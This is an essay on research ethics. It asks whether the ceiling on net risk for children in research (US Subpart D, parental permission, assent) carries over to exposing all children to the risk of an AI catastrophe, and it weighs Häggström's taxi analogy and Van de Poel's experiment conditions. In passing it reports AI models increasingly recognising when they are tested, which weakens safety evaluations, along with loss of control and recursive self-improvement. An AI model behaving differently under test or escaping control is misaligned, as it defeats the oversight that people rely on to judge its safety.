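# How children's exposure to AI risk differs from enrolling a child in research

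## How research on children is authorised

Research on children is subject to stricter rules than research on adults. Typically a parent must agree before a child takes part, an independent committee must approve the study, and the risk must stay within a limit that no parent can lift. These rules apply to particular children in a particular study, whereas the development of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) may expose all children, along with everyone else, to a risk of human extinction or of harm of comparable scale and permanence. If a parent may not accept more than a small risk for one child, it might seem to follow that nobody could accept a risk of catastrophe on behalf of all children. Whether it does follow depends on how the research rules work and why they exist.

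### Why children are a special case

A doctor who takes blood to treat a patient acts for that patient, whereas a researcher who takes blood to learn how fast children clear a drug acts mostly for future patients. When the subject is a competent adult, her informed consent is much of what makes this acceptable. Sim and Wrigley (2026), in *Proxy consent to clinical research participation*, describe the essential function of consent as making permissible what would be impermissible without it. In this sense, people authorise an act that would otherwise wrong someone when they make it permissible by a decision they have the standing to take. An adult volunteer does this when she agrees to have her blood taken for research.

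A child cannot. Guidance from HHS, the US Department of Health and Human Services, treats the inability to consent as part of the definition: a child, for research purposes, is anyone below the legal age for agreeing to the procedures in the study, under local law. (A sixteen-year-old who may legally agree to a particular treatment can therefore count as an adult in a study of that treatment alone.)

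*Does benefit justify research with children?* (Binik, 2017) gives an example of research that is hard to justify by its benefit to the children who take part. Researchers take repeated bone marrow samples from children with leukaemia to learn how marrow recovers, and nobody expects the samples to help those children. The same difficulty arises in every trial that offers children a medical benefit, because these trials also include procedures that serve only the research question.

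One response is to forbid any risky research on children. German guidelines of 1931, perhaps the first systematic research guidelines, prohibited research that "in any way endangers the child". Wendler (2006) argues in *Three Steps to Protecting Pediatric Research Participants from Excessive Risks* that such a ban could cripple efforts to make children's medicines safe and effective. Drug development often needs an early study of how the body handles the drug, so that later trials use the right dose. The children in that study usually gain nothing that makes up for the risk. Sim and Wrigley also object that blanket bans treat being unable to consent as a refusal.

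### Review and sorting under the US rules

The US rules are a convenient model because they set out each step separately. They are in Subpart D of 45 CFR 46, part of the Code of Federal Regulations, and cover all research on children that the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) conducts or supports. HHS issued them in 1983 as a final rule, *Additional Protections for Children Involved as Subjects In Research*, which adopted, with some changes, the recommendations of a national commission on human subjects.

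A study goes first to an institutional review board, a committee of at least five people. eCFR's *Protection of Human Subjects*, the online text of the regulations as of June 2026, requires at least one member with mainly non-scientific concerns and at least one with no affiliation with the institution. It bars anyone with a conflicting interest in a project from helping to review it. The board can approve a study, demand changes or reject it, and the institution's officials cannot overrule a rejection. The board can also suspend a study later if subjects suffer unexpected serious harm.

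The board weighs the risks to subjects against the benefits to them and the importance of the knowledge the research may produce. It should not consider the possible long-range effects of applying that knowledge, such as effects on public policy. When it reviews a trial of a new technique, for example, it considers the risks to the people in the trial but not how the technique might later affect everyone else.

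For a study on children, the board must then decide how much risk the study carries and whether it offers the prospect of direct benefit, meaning a benefit the child may gain from the procedure itself and not from the knowledge it produces. These two judgments determine which of the four categories in HHS's Subpart D the study falls into.

| Category | Main condition for approval | Parental permission |
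|---|---|---|
| No more than minimal risk (§46.404) | The risk stays within the minimal-risk standard | One parent may be enough |
| More than minimal risk, with a prospect of direct benefit (§46.405) | The expected benefit to the same child justifies the risk | One parent may be enough |
| Minor increase over minimal risk, no direct benefit (§46.406) | The procedure resembles experiences the children have anyway, and the study should yield vital knowledge about their own disorder or condition | Both parents, as a rule |
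| Research that fits none of these (§46.407) | The study addresses a serious problem affecting children's health or welfare, and the Secretary of HHS approves it | Both parents, as a rule |

The last row sets no fixed upper limit on risk. Instead, the Secretary consults a panel of experts, gives the public a chance to comment, and must determine that the research will follow "sound ethical principles". Parents and children still have to agree. So the limit on risk is firm for review boards and parents, but somewhat less firm for the government, which can approve riskier research through this public process.

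### Minimal risk

Most of this scheme depends on the definition of minimal risk. Risk is minimal when the likelihood and size of the harm or discomfort that researchers anticipate are "not greater in and of themselves than those ordinarily encountered in daily life", or in routine physical or psychological examinations. *A Defense of The-Risks-of-Daily-Life* (Binik, 2017) uses the everyday example of a car trip to the grocery store. Most parents make the trip without looking up accident statistics. Car crashes kill children, so the example also shows that a minimal risk can include a very bad outcome if that outcome is improbable enough. HHS's guidance gives a research example, a school study of how children respond to music.

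The definition leaves open whose daily life sets the standard. According to *Overcoming burdens in the regulation of clinical research in children*, the national commission had tied it to healthy children, but the current regulation names no group. Wendler notes that a daily-life standard, read literally, would seem to let researchers expose children in war-torn areas to enormous risks for the benefit of others. The South African Medical Research Council avoids this by specifying people in a stable society. Binik would use the daily lives of children who are doing well.

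Review boards also disagree about which procedures count as minimal risk. The *Tip Sheet* from the University of California, San Francisco lists blood samples from children, within limits, as a standard example of minimal risk. But in a survey of review-board chairs by Shah, which *Parental and staff perspectives of NICU research procedures* cites, 18% rated a single blood draw as more than minimal risk, and only 48% rated an MRI scan without sedation as minimal risk. The regulations deliberately leave that judgement to each board, which explains some of the variation.

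### Finding the net risk

Almost every trial mixes procedures that may help the child with procedures that cannot, so judging the study as a whole would let the benefits of some procedures hide the risks of others. Charles Weijer and Paul Miller proposed component analysis to prevent this. *The risk-benefit task of research ethics committees* explains that, under this method, a board evaluates each procedure separately and may not use the probable benefits of one to justify the risks of another.

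Wendler sets out a similar method in three steps, using a malaria trial as his example. The same steps work for an asthma trial in which all the children get their usual inhaler, a randomly chosen half also get a new drug, and every child gives one extra blood sample for research.

The board first identifies the care the children would receive anyway. They would use the inhaler with or without the trial, so the board excludes its risks and assesses only those of the new drug and the extra blood draw.

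Next the board compares each of these with the alternatives open to the children, including doing nothing. If earlier experience with the drug, perhaps in adults, suggests that its expected balance of benefits and risks for the child is at least as good as that of the inhaler alone, the drug carries no net risk, even if it has side effects. If the balance is worse, the difference is the drug's net risk. The blood draw cannot help the child, so all of its risk is net risk.

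The board must then compare the study's risks with those that average healthy children face in daily life, not those the asthma patients face. Children who see doctors often may be used to needles, but Wendler warns that calling one more needle minimal risk for that reason would exploit them for being ill. The extra needle could also be riskier for them, since a child who already gives a lot of blood is more likely to develop anaemia from giving more.

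If the researchers also wanted a sample of lung tissue for their own purposes, that procedure would have to be justified separately, however promising the drug was. Wendler observes that clinicians in ordinary medicine consider any net risk inappropriate, whereas in research a low net risk is acceptable.

### Permission, assent and withdrawal

When a board approves a study, it has decided only that researchers may approach families. Parents then give or refuse permission, which HHS defines as their agreement to the child's participation. Permission, together with the child's own agreement, stands in for what Sim and Wrigley call first-hand consent, the kind that comes from the person taking part. Parents receive the information that an adult volunteer would receive about purpose, procedures, risks and alternatives. (Separate rules cover children who have no parent able to decide.)

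The child may also have to assent, which means actively agreeing, not merely failing to object. The board decides whether the children are capable of assenting, taking into account their age, maturity and psychological state. If the board requires assent, a child's refusal overrides the parents' permission. A ten-year-old whom the board considers capable can therefore refuse the extra blood draw in the asthma trial. The board may drop the requirement when a study offers a benefit that is important to the child's health and available only through the research.

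Researchers must tell families that taking part is voluntary and that the child may leave the study at any time without penalty or loss of any benefit the child would otherwise receive. If a child reaches the age of consent during a study, HHS's guidance is that investigators should normally obtain the new adult's own consent, because the earlier permission and assent are not equivalent to it.

### Permission and the risk ceiling

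Parental permission and the risk ceiling are separate safeguards. A parent may give or refuse permission, but the ceiling caps net risk whatever the parent wants. Under the ordinary categories, even a willing parent therefore cannot volunteer a healthy child for the lung sample. A board may waive permission under some conditions, but the general waiver is available only for research of no more than minimal risk, so the ceiling still applies to research done under that waiver.

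Binik describes the ceiling as an addition to the requirements that protect competent adults. An adult can agree to a good deal of risk for the sake of science if the board finds the risk reasonable. The American rules are not unusual in setting such a ceiling. Sim and Wrigley cite the Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's code for medical research, which allows research on people who cannot consent only if it is likely to benefit them personally or carries no more than minimal risk and burden.

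The most common reason given for requiring parental permission is that it protects the child's welfare. *Children and bioethics* presents parents as the people who usually know a child best and care most, and permission as a check on the power of whoever is asking. Parents can also consider things a review board can't, such as a child's panic at needles, because the board assesses types of children in advance and never meets the particular child. On this view, permission is a filter against unsuitable research, and parents have no claim of their own to give the child's body to science.

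Others do give parents such a claim. *The ethical issues regarding consent to clinical trials*, a review of the literature on trials with newborns, collects several arguments for it: that deciding for a child is part of being a parent, that the family has a right to privacy, and that raising children is part of how people conduct their own lives. These arguments would make a parent's agreement more than a screening step, but they do less to explain why it should count as the child's own agreement.

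Sim and Wrigley discuss two standard tests for proxies, the people or bodies that decide for someone who cannot. Neither settles whether a child may be enrolled in research that does not benefit the child. Under substituted judgment, the proxy tries to reach the decision the person would have made, which cannot work as intended for someone who has never been competent to form a view. Under best interests, the proxy picks what is best for the person, and a blood draw for the benefit of strangers is not obviously best for whoever gives the blood. The theologian Paul Ramsey concluded that parents may not permit research unrelated to the child's own treatment. His classic opponent, Richard McCormick, held that they may permit it at low risk, because the child ought to want to help.

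The reasons for the ceiling are partly the same. One is welfare, since a cap limits how much any child can lose, including a child whose parents have misjudged the risk. Another is that nobody should use a child for other people's ends. Unlike a small child, an adult who consents has taken on the researchers' project, at least to some extent. This second reason is harder to reconcile with a ceiling, because even a slight use of a child is still a use. Taken strictly, it leads back to the German rule of 1931.

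Some ethicists have therefore looked for a benefit to the child. They have suggested moral education, which does nothing for an infant. Wendler has suggested that contributing to a valuable project makes a child's life go better even if the child never understands it. Binik gives the counterexample of a baby photographed asleep at a rally. The photograph helps the cause, but neither the baby nor her parents ever learn of it, and it is hard to see how it makes her life better. Binik also points out that if these broader benefits justify only risks below the usual threshold, then the threshold, rather than the benefits, justifies those risks.

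A third justification starts from the limits of parental authority. Terrence Ackerman argued that parents may impose some things on children that do not benefit them, such as washing the dishes or waiting a long time in the emergency room while a doctor treats a sibling's broken bone. On this view, research may go only as far as it is appropriate for parents to go in a child's moral education. Binik finds this standard hard to apply because good parents disagree about what is appropriate. James Mill, for example, had his son learning Greek at three. Binik also thinks that the legal threshold for abuse and neglect would be far too loose a limit.

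Defenders of the daily-life limit on research risk justify it in different ways. Some argue that a child in a clinic is not on the playground, so the risks of research replace everyday ones. Binik replies that this holds only during the procedure, since a child may go cycling afterwards with an experimental drug still in her blood. She argues instead that people accept everyday risks as a reasonable trade for the kind of life they want to lead together. Wendler doubts that this acceptance is reasoned. He thinks people mostly ignore everyday risks for psychological reasons that cannot justify exposing a child to the same level of risk in a laboratory. He prefers to compare research with the charitable work that society lets children do, such as planting crops or visiting the sick.

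## The argument from research to AI risk, and how to test a difference

Ethicists disagree about why the ceiling on research risk exists, but many of them accept a low one, and it is tempting to reason from it to AI. There seems to be no standard published version of the argument. A reconstruction might run:

1. A parent may not accept more than a low net risk for a child.
2. The risk of a catastrophe from advanced AI is far higher than that, or the harm far graver.
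3. No other proxy has more authority than a parent to accept risks for a child.
4. Therefore no proxy could authorise exposing children to the risk of an AI catastrophe.

The comparison works only if the AI risk is also a net risk, meaning that no expected benefit to the same child offsets it. The "or" in the premise about AI also makes the premise too broad. Even when the harm is grave, its probability must be more than negligible, or the same reasoning would forbid driving a child to the grocery store.

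### Moral, legal and empirical premises

The premise about parents is partly a legal claim and partly a moral one. The legal claim is roughly true of the studies that Subpart D covers. But Subpart D does not govern a company that trains and sells an AI model, and under the federal rules, review boards should not consider the long-range effects of applying new knowledge. The legal claim therefore falls far short of establishing the conclusion.

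The moral version might, but ethicists contest it. Ramsey would have set the limit at zero, and those who defend a low limit disagree about what justifies it. The premise as stated is also broader than anything these ethicists argue for, because they are writing about research. For example, a parent who moves the family to a city with worse air for a job accepts some net risk for the child, and few people would want a committee to review that decision.

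By contrast, the likelihood of an AI catastrophe is an empirical question, although nobody can answer it by experiment. Calling the harm "graver" adds a value judgement, but one that few people would dispute if the harm is everyone's death.

The premise about other proxies is both moral and legal, and US research law fits it imperfectly. The Secretary of Health and Human Services can approve research that a review board cannot. Parents can still refuse, so this power adds to their permission rather than replacing it, even though the Secretary seems to have more authority than a parent.

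The conclusion is a fairly narrow moral claim about whether anyone could authorise the exposure. It leaves open whether developing AI is wrong.

### How large the risk is

In September 2026 several people who build AI said publicly that it could kill everyone. On 9 September Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, after three years of research there and at OpenAI. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about dangers of AI development* (2026), an Associated Press report, quotes him accusing both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". Superintelligence means AI that far outperforms people at almost any intellectual task.

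Two Anthropic employees backed him. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. According to an opinion column on TechCentral.ie, he added that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. Samuel Marks said that extinction or something similarly bad could happen within a few years, and that more senior employees tend to be more worried. Anthropic replied that its models have some of the strongest safeguards in the industry.

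Hubinger thinks the risk from current models is low and worries instead about recursive self-improvement, in which companies hand AI development over to AI systems, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81*. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has also voiced concern about losing control of AI, but says his company is pursuing self-improvement because it sees no other way to stay at the frontier. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk said they agreed. President Trump called the claim that AI will take over the world a hoax. In November, *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (Combs, 2026) reported on opposition to the company's stock-market flotation.

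These statements are good evidence of what some well-placed people believe but weaker evidence of the probability itself, and two employees who chose to reply to a viral post are not a representative sample of the field. Surveys are somewhat better evidence. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* reproduces one from December 2024 in which the median researcher put the probability of extinction or extreme disempowerment at 10%. A quarter said 1% or less, and another quarter said 25% or more. Disempowerment is a broader outcome than Hubinger's, since people could lose control of their future without dying. Hanania concludes that the field cannot agree on anything.

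The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) came out in February with guidance from more than 100 experts. It distinguishes frontier risks that already cause documented harm from those that are uncertain but could be severe, and covers loss of control. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may lock in measures that do not work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed. They also warn that safety testing has become less reliable because models more often distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed. The report's senior advisers included Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, who have both warned about extinction, and Arvind Narayanan, a prominent sceptic, but it does not necessarily represent their views.

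Narayanan and his fellow Princeton researcher Sayash Kapoor object to the numbers. In 2026 they republished a 2024 essay under the title *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*. They point out that an insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers, but no set of past events resembles extinction by AI. A good theory can sometimes make up for missing records. Astronomers can estimate the risk of an asteroid impact partly because asteroids are a purely physical system. Nobody has a comparable theory of AI, so forecasters have to rely on their own judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor think policymakers mistake these figures for the output of a tested method, though they don't accuse forecasters of dishonesty or object to forecasting in general.

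Someone can distrust a numerical estimate of the risk without thinking the risk is low. Narayanan and Kapoor gave a reason for thinking it is low in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They treat AI as a technology like electricity or the internet, which can transform society, and reject the picture of it as something like a separate species with its own intelligence. Gary Marcus, another critic of the industry, takes a middle position. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* quotes him as saying that Coxon exaggerates what AI is likely to do soon but gives a plausible and disconcerting account of how the two companies think.

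Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, suggests that people on both sides of the AI risk debate are sincere but start from different assumptions. Many dismiss the danger because they find it implausible that an AI would turn on humanity. Nielsen thinks the danger remains even if no AI does, because a system that understands biology deeply enough to transform medicine could also help a doomsday cult design a virus. He thinks the best sceptical reply is that institutions will deal with such threats as they appear, as they mostly have before, but he doubts they could adapt fast enough if these abilities arrived suddenly.

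The argument from research only needs the probability to be more than negligible, not an exact figure. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection therefore weakens it only a little, because a risk that nobody can measure is not necessarily small. But since such a risk could be small or large, a lot depends on who has the burden of proof. Researchers have to satisfy a review board before they start, and a board with no idea how dangerous a procedure was could hardly classify it as minimal risk. Narayanan and Kapoor instead put the burden on a government that wants to restrict people, for example by limiting the release of AI models. They think it must justify the restriction on grounds that reasonable people could not reject. Anyone who applies the research standard to AI is therefore also adopting a burden of proof that Narayanan and Kapoor do not accept.

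### How arguments from analogy work

Even if the risk is appreciable, the conclusion depends on an analogy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), an analogical argument cites accepted similarities between two things to support the conclusion that they are similar in some further way. This usually gives the conclusion some support but does not prove it.

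*Drinking, Texting, and Moral Arguments from Analogy* gives a simple example: driving drunk is wrong, texting while driving is relevantly similar to driving drunk, and therefore texting while driving is wrong. The argument from research, put in the same form, is missing the premise that exposing all children to the risk of an AI catastrophe is relevantly similar to enrolling a child in a study. The gap is easy to miss in the numbered version because its first line leaves out the words "in research".

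Whether two cases are relevantly similar depends on why the familiar one is wrong. If drunk driving is wrong because it exposes people to unnecessary danger, then texting while driving is wrong for the same reason. A driver can put down a phone in a second but cannot sober up at will. That difference doesn't excuse texting, because it doesn't make the road any safer while she is typing. A difference that removed the danger, such as the car being parked, would excuse it.

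Philosophers disagree about how to understand and assess analogical arguments in ethics (Spielthenner 2014). Waller, in *Classifying and Analyzing Analogies*, argues that the analogies typical of law and ethics are deductive, while Trudy Govier treats them as a separate kind of reasoning. On a deductive reading, the research case helps identify a principle, perhaps that nobody may expose a child to more than a low net risk for other people's benefit. If the principle is true and covers AI, the conclusion follows, so a critic has to reject the principle or narrow it. On Govier's reading, each relevant difference between research and AI weakens the argument.

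Either way, the critic has to look at the reasons behind the research rules. The analogy also fails if those reasons are bad, because a limit on research risk that nobody can justify gives no guidance about AI.

### A test for differences

Some parts of the research rules make it possible for a parent to say yes on a child's behalf. The ceiling limits what the parent can say yes to. This suggests a test for any difference between research and AI:

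- It weakens the conclusion if it removes a reason for the ceiling.
- It strengthens the conclusion if it removes something that made permission possible.
- It is neutral if it does neither.

Only some differences between studies affect whether a risk to a child is acceptable. Suppose a study includes a sixteen-year-old who may legally agree to its procedures herself. One reason to limit the risk to children in research is that a small child cannot take on the researchers' project as her own. This girl can, so the case for holding her to a child's limit is weaker. If researchers take blood from ten-year-olds and tell the parents afterwards, the risk is tiny, but the parents had no chance to refuse, so the usual basis for accepting even a tiny risk is missing. Moving a study from a hospital to a school, with the same procedures and safeguards, doesn't change whether its risk is acceptable.

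The test is harder to apply when the ceiling has more than one rationale. A difference that removed the worry about using children for others' ends would still leave the worry about how much they can lose, and would not persuade anyone who cares only about welfare. Some differences may also remove both a reason for the ceiling and a condition of permission. If the remaining reasons are enough to support a ceiling, the conclusion survives and the missing condition strengthens it. If they aren't, the ceiling no longer applies, but the proxy may still lack the standing to agree.

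Differences in the amount of risk belong under the premise about how large the risk is. However much a difference strengthens the conclusion, the conclusion is still only that no proxy could authorise the exposure. If the exposure needed no authorisation, this conclusion would be true but unimportant.

### Häggström's taxi

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the Swedish mathematician Häggström (2025) imagines a passenger in a taxi with her two closest family members. The bridge ahead has begun to lift for a ship, and the driver asks whether he should try to jump the gap. This would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car. Häggström considers it obvious that she should say no. He then compares the driver with Altman, who in August 2025 was deciding whether to release OpenAI's next model, GPT-5. He names three differences between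 them, and thinks all three give Altman more reason for restraint than the driver.

The taxi case has no regulatory ceiling, so the test needs a small adjustment. The reasons for the ceiling correspond to whatever makes the jump a bad idea, and parental permission corresponds to the passengers' answer.

Häggström's first difference is that the passengers know the probability of a crash, whereas nobody has a reliable probability for a catastrophe caused by a new AI model. Häggström is right that this matters for permission, because passengers can't give an informed answer without an estimate of the risk. But ignorance does not make the danger any greater. If the driver thought the chance of a crash was equally likely to be zero or 2%, the passengers' overall chance of dying would be 1%, the same as if the driver knew the chance of a crash was 1%.

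Häggström's own historical example is the first nuclear test, in 1945. Physicists had considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They thought it very unlikely, but the report on the question still called for further work. The test went ahead, and it is now clear that the atmosphere could not have ignited. Ignorance about a risk is therefore not enough to justify more restraint than a 1% risk demands, and Häggström makes two further claims. He puts the current risk from AI in double-digit percentages, and he thinks that developers should have to show that it is small. Sceptics would dispute the first claim and perhaps the second.

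He also points out that AI puts eight billion lives at stake instead of four, and could do far more good than saving five minutes. Suppose the passenger has forty years left to live. A 1% chance of losing them shortens her life by nearly five months on average, which is absurdly more than the five minutes she saves. Adding passengers doesn't change this, because each of them faces the same trade, but a larger gain for each person does. If AI led to medical advances that gave everyone an extra year of life, the gain would outweigh a 1% risk by this crude calculation, though a single model such as GPT-5 would be unlikely to achieve that much.

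Häggström says that in both cases the possible harm is many orders of magnitude greater than the hoped-for good. That is clear when the good is five minutes, but much less clear when it is a technology that might cure diseases. Extinction, however, would destroy things that a car crash would not, including every later generation. The greater harm calls for more restraint, but the greater benefit removes part of the reason for refusing, and Häggström is too quick to say that the difference between the cases points only one way.

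His remaining difference is that the driver asks, while Altman has asked very few of the people whose lives he may be risking, or none. This one fits the test well. Had three adult passengers all said yes, they would have accepted the danger for themselves, and the driver would have had an answer to the charge that he wronged them. Without the question there can be no such answer. (Häggström himself doubts that medicine's model of informed consent suits projects that affect everyone.)

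The case changes, however, if one of the family members in the back seat is four years old, because the passenger who answers the driver is then answering partly for the child. She can refuse on the child's behalf, but her agreement would not make a 1% chance of the child's death acceptable for the sake of five minutes. A driver who jumps without asking takes away her chance to refuse, but not the power to agree for the child, which she never had at that level of risk.

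## Children are not enrolled

The driver in Häggström's taxi does not need the four-year-old in the back seat to make the jump. If she dies, it will be because she happened to be in the car. The asthma trial, however, cannot run without children. An investigator decides which children qualify by age and diagnosis, approaches their families, tests the drug on the children, takes their blood and keeps the results.

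Nobody picks out children to face the risk of an AI catastrophe or studies what facing it does to them. A critic could say that the argument from research therefore fails, because the rules protect research subjects and these children are not subjects.

### Who counts as a research subject

The HHS regulations define research as a systematic investigation, including testing and evaluation, "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". According to Marshall University, the US Food and Drug Administration defines it as any experiment that involves a test article, such as a new drug, and at least one human subject.

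The Code of Federal Regulations (2020) defines a human subject as a living individual about whom an investigator obtains information or biological samples by intervening or interacting with that individual. The definition also covers living people whose identifiable private information the investigator works with. Changes to a person's surroundings count as interventions only if somebody makes them "for research purposes".

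AI development partly fits the definition of research. Companies that build frontier models, the most capable of their time, test them systematically and publish some of what they learn. But much of the work is ordinary product development, and the companies keep those results private. Children exposed to AI risk fit the definition of a human subject much less well. A developer can train a model without learning anything about a particular six-year-old in rural Peru. A catastrophe would drastically change her surroundings, but nobody would be changing them for research.

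A child who chats with an AI system is closer to being a research subject. If the developer stores the conversation and studies how she responds, an investigator has obtained information about her. But she and the girl in Peru face the same risk of catastrophe. Deleting her conversations would end her part in the study but would not change that risk.

### Using children and endangering them

One reason for the ceiling on research risk is that nobody should use a child for other people's ends. Whether children are enrolled makes a large difference to how far this reason applies. The researchers in Binik's leukaemia example need the children's bone marrow, whereas an AI company needs nothing from most of the children it may be endangering and could operate if they did not exist.

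Many philosophers give weight to a related distinction, between harm that people intend and harm that they merely foresee. According to the doctrine of double effect, which goes back to Thomas Aquinas, it can be permissible to cause a harm as a side effect of doing something good, even when it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to that good. In the usual example, one bomber pilot bombs civilians to break the enemy's morale, and another bombs a weapons factory, knowing that the explosion will kill people who live nearby. If all the civilians survive, the first pilot has failed, but the second has still achieved his aim. The second pilot's bombing is permissible only if the good it does is in proportion to the harm.

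In both research and AI development, harm to a child is normally a side effect. A bruise from a needle, for example, adds nothing to a study's data, and the researchers would be glad if no child ever bruised. The difference is that researchers intend the child's involvement, whereas AI developers don't. Mollen (2025), in *Prototype Ethics*, a dissertation on testing technology outside the laboratory, makes a similar distinction between people whom an experimenter means to involve and people whom the experiment affects unintentionally.

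Using a child in research can wrong her even if it doesn't harm her. If a researcher secretly swabs a sleeping baby's cheek, the baby comes to no harm, but her parents would be right to be angry. A stranger who drives past the baby's house wrongs her only if he drives dangerously. A child exposed to the risk of an AI catastrophe is like the baby whose house the stranger drives past. She can complain that someone has endangered her, but not that anyone has used her.

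How much it matters that children are not enrolled depends on the size of the risk. A cheek swab and a lung biopsy both use the child, arguably to the same degree, so the objection to using children can't explain why a parent may permit the swab but not the biopsy. The most obvious explanation is the child's welfare. The objection to use matters most when the risk is tiny, because there is hardly any danger to object to. When the danger is large, the objection adds little to the case against exposing the child, so its absence does little to justify the exposure.

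### People outside the study

Research can also endanger people who never enrolled. If a trial of a live vaccine leaves the vaccinated children briefly infectious, one of them could infect a classmate. Mollen calls people like this classmate "research bystanders", a term borrowed from Jonathan Kimmelman.

The US criteria for approving a study concern risks to subjects, and the classmate isn't one. J. J. Keller's *Criteria for IRB approval of research* shows that the rules for pesticide studies also include the instruction to disregard the long-range effects of applying new knowledge. This instruction more likely reflects the limits of a hospital committee's expertise than a belief that risks to outsiders don't matter. Such a committee is well placed to judge the risks of a needle but badly placed to judge what a discovery will do to the world, so somebody else should judge that. An AI catastrophe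 could fall outside this kind of board's review in two ways. People might misuse a finished model, which would be an effect of applying the knowledge, or developers might lose control of a model during testing, in which case everyone would be a bystander.

In March 2018 a self-driving car that Uber was testing on public roads killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a four-lane road near Tempe, Arizona. Mollen blames a poorly designed experiment. The software failed to identify her as something the car might hit, the human monitor was distracted by a phone, and neither Uber nor the state had told the public about the test. Herzberg was not enrolled in a study, and it is hard to see how that made the danger to her more acceptable, since a volunteer would at least have had an information sheet and a chance to refuse.

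Uber could not have listed in advance the people its cars would encounter. Without such a list, Mollen points out, a company cannot ask people's permission, give extra protection to the vulnerable ones or find everyone it has harmed. He calls this the identification problem. His extreme example is France's nuclear testing in the Algerian Sahara around 1960. By the time France offered compensation, in 2010, many of the people affected had died or were difficult to identify. A risk of human extinction is an exception because everyone bears it, though it would still be difficult to ask everyone's permission.

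### Technology as an experiment on society

Some ethicists would reply that children are subjects, because the experiment is on society as a whole. In their textbook *Ethics in Engineering*, first published in 1983, Martin and Schinzinger described engineering as a form of social experimentation that should require informed consent. They proposed that when the individuals affected could not be readily identified, a group representing people with similar interests and exposure could consent for them.

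Van de Poel (2015), in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, calls a technology experimental when people have too little experience of operating it to judge its benefits and risks. Google Glass was experimental when it was introduced, while a new bridge of a known design is not. Nuclear power has been in use long enough that it is no longer experimental in some respects, but keeping its waste safe for up to 10,000 years still is. Frontier AI easily meets the definition, since each generation of models may do things that nobody has seen a model do.

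Developers also learn from the public, somewhat as investigators learn from subjects. Mollen explains that laboratory benchmarks may test only for known abilities, and that the scale of large language models makes their behaviour hard to predict, so people discover some of what a model does only by using it. New York City's public schools, for example, have tested whether such models can help with lesson planning. Linnet Taylor's essay in Issues in Science and Technology, *AI Lacks Ethic Checks for Human Experimentation*, calls generative AI "an extreme case of unregulated experimentation-as-innovation". Taylor says the habit of treating software as a "continual beta", never quite finished, lets companies observe their users in real time.

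This partly restores the objection that someone is using the child. If a company releases a chatbot to learn what goes wrong, the children it harms are a source of knowledge, and nobody has asked their parents. But the objection applies only to harms that somebody survives to record. Nobody can be exposing children to the risk of extinction for the sake of data, because nobody would be left to learn from it.

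In *Experiments on Socio-Technical Systems*, Kroes (2015) doubts that introducing a new technology is an experiment in the usual sense. A laboratory experimenter stands outside the system under study, sets its conditions and can normally stop the experiment. A technology such as an electricity grid includes operators, companies and laws as well as cables. The people involved can change it from within, for instance by going on strike, and no one controls it from outside. Kroes concludes that people should be cautious about applying principles for experiments, such as informed consent, to technologies.

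US regulators once considered a similar distinction. According to the National Academies' *Tracing Changes in Regulatory Language*, one version of a 1979 proposal would have exempted large-scale studies of the effects of proposed social or economic change from the research rules.

Kroes's argument about the word "experiment" is persuasive, but it does little to defend exposing children to a risk. Trials on children are tolerable partly because an investigator can end them, and Kroes himself notes that experimenters can lose this power, as they did in the test that led to the Chernobyl disaster. An exposure that nobody can stop looks less like an experiment, but it also looks more dangerous.

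### Van de Poel's conditions applied to frontier AI

Van de Poel derives sixteen conditions for an acceptable social experiment from four principles of medical ethics (avoid harm, do good, respect autonomy, be just), rather than simply transferring the research rules to technology. He did not write the conditions for AI, but they are general enough to apply to it.

Seven of them aim to limit harm. Developers should exhaust other reasonable ways of learning about a technology's risks before introducing it. AI companies do test their models, but a good result is weaker evidence now that models more often recognise when they are being tested. Developers should then monitor the technology and be able and willing to change or stop it. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but not one that people have downloaded. OpenAI's stated reason for pursuing self-improving AI suggests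 that a company's willingness to change or stop a technology depends on competition as much as conscience.

The rest of this group concerns caution about scale. Developers should contain risks as far as they reasonably can, expand in deliberate steps, and avoid locking society into one option or weakening its ability to recover from surprises. Releasing a model to a small group first is one such step, and it works well for limiting the harm from a chatbot that gives bad medical advice. It would do little about recursive self-improvement, the danger that worries Hubinger, because that could go wrong inside a company before the public had used the result.

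Van de Poel's condition on doing good requires only that it be reasonable to expect social benefits. They need not outweigh the risks, because nobody knows enough about an experimental technology to weigh them. Frontier AI probably meets this condition. A review board could not approve a risky drug trial for children on those terms, because the expected benefit to the child has to justify the risk. Van de Poel also requires responsibilities to be clear, which is difficult when one company trains a model, another builds a product on it and a government department buys the product.

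Four conditions take the place of individual consent: people should have information about the experiment, a democratically legitimate body should approve it, and those affected should be able to influence it and to withdraw. Legislatures have regulated parts of AI development, but regulating an industry does not amount to approving a risk of extinction. It is unclear whether a whole population's agreement could make up for a child's missing consent, or what withdrawal could mean here.

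The remaining conditions concern justice, and children fare worst under them. Van de Poel would keep vulnerable people out of the experiment, protect them more than others, or make sure that they particularly benefit from it. Nobody can keep children out of a catastrophe that affects everyone, and it is hard to think of a measure that would protect a six-year-old from extinction without protecting her parents equally. That leaves only the possibility that children benefit more than others. The burdens and benefits should also be fairly distributed, and anyone who does harm should reverse it or, failing that, compensate for it. A risk that falls on everyone may be fairly distributed in one sense, but extinction cannot be reversed and leaves nobody to compensate.

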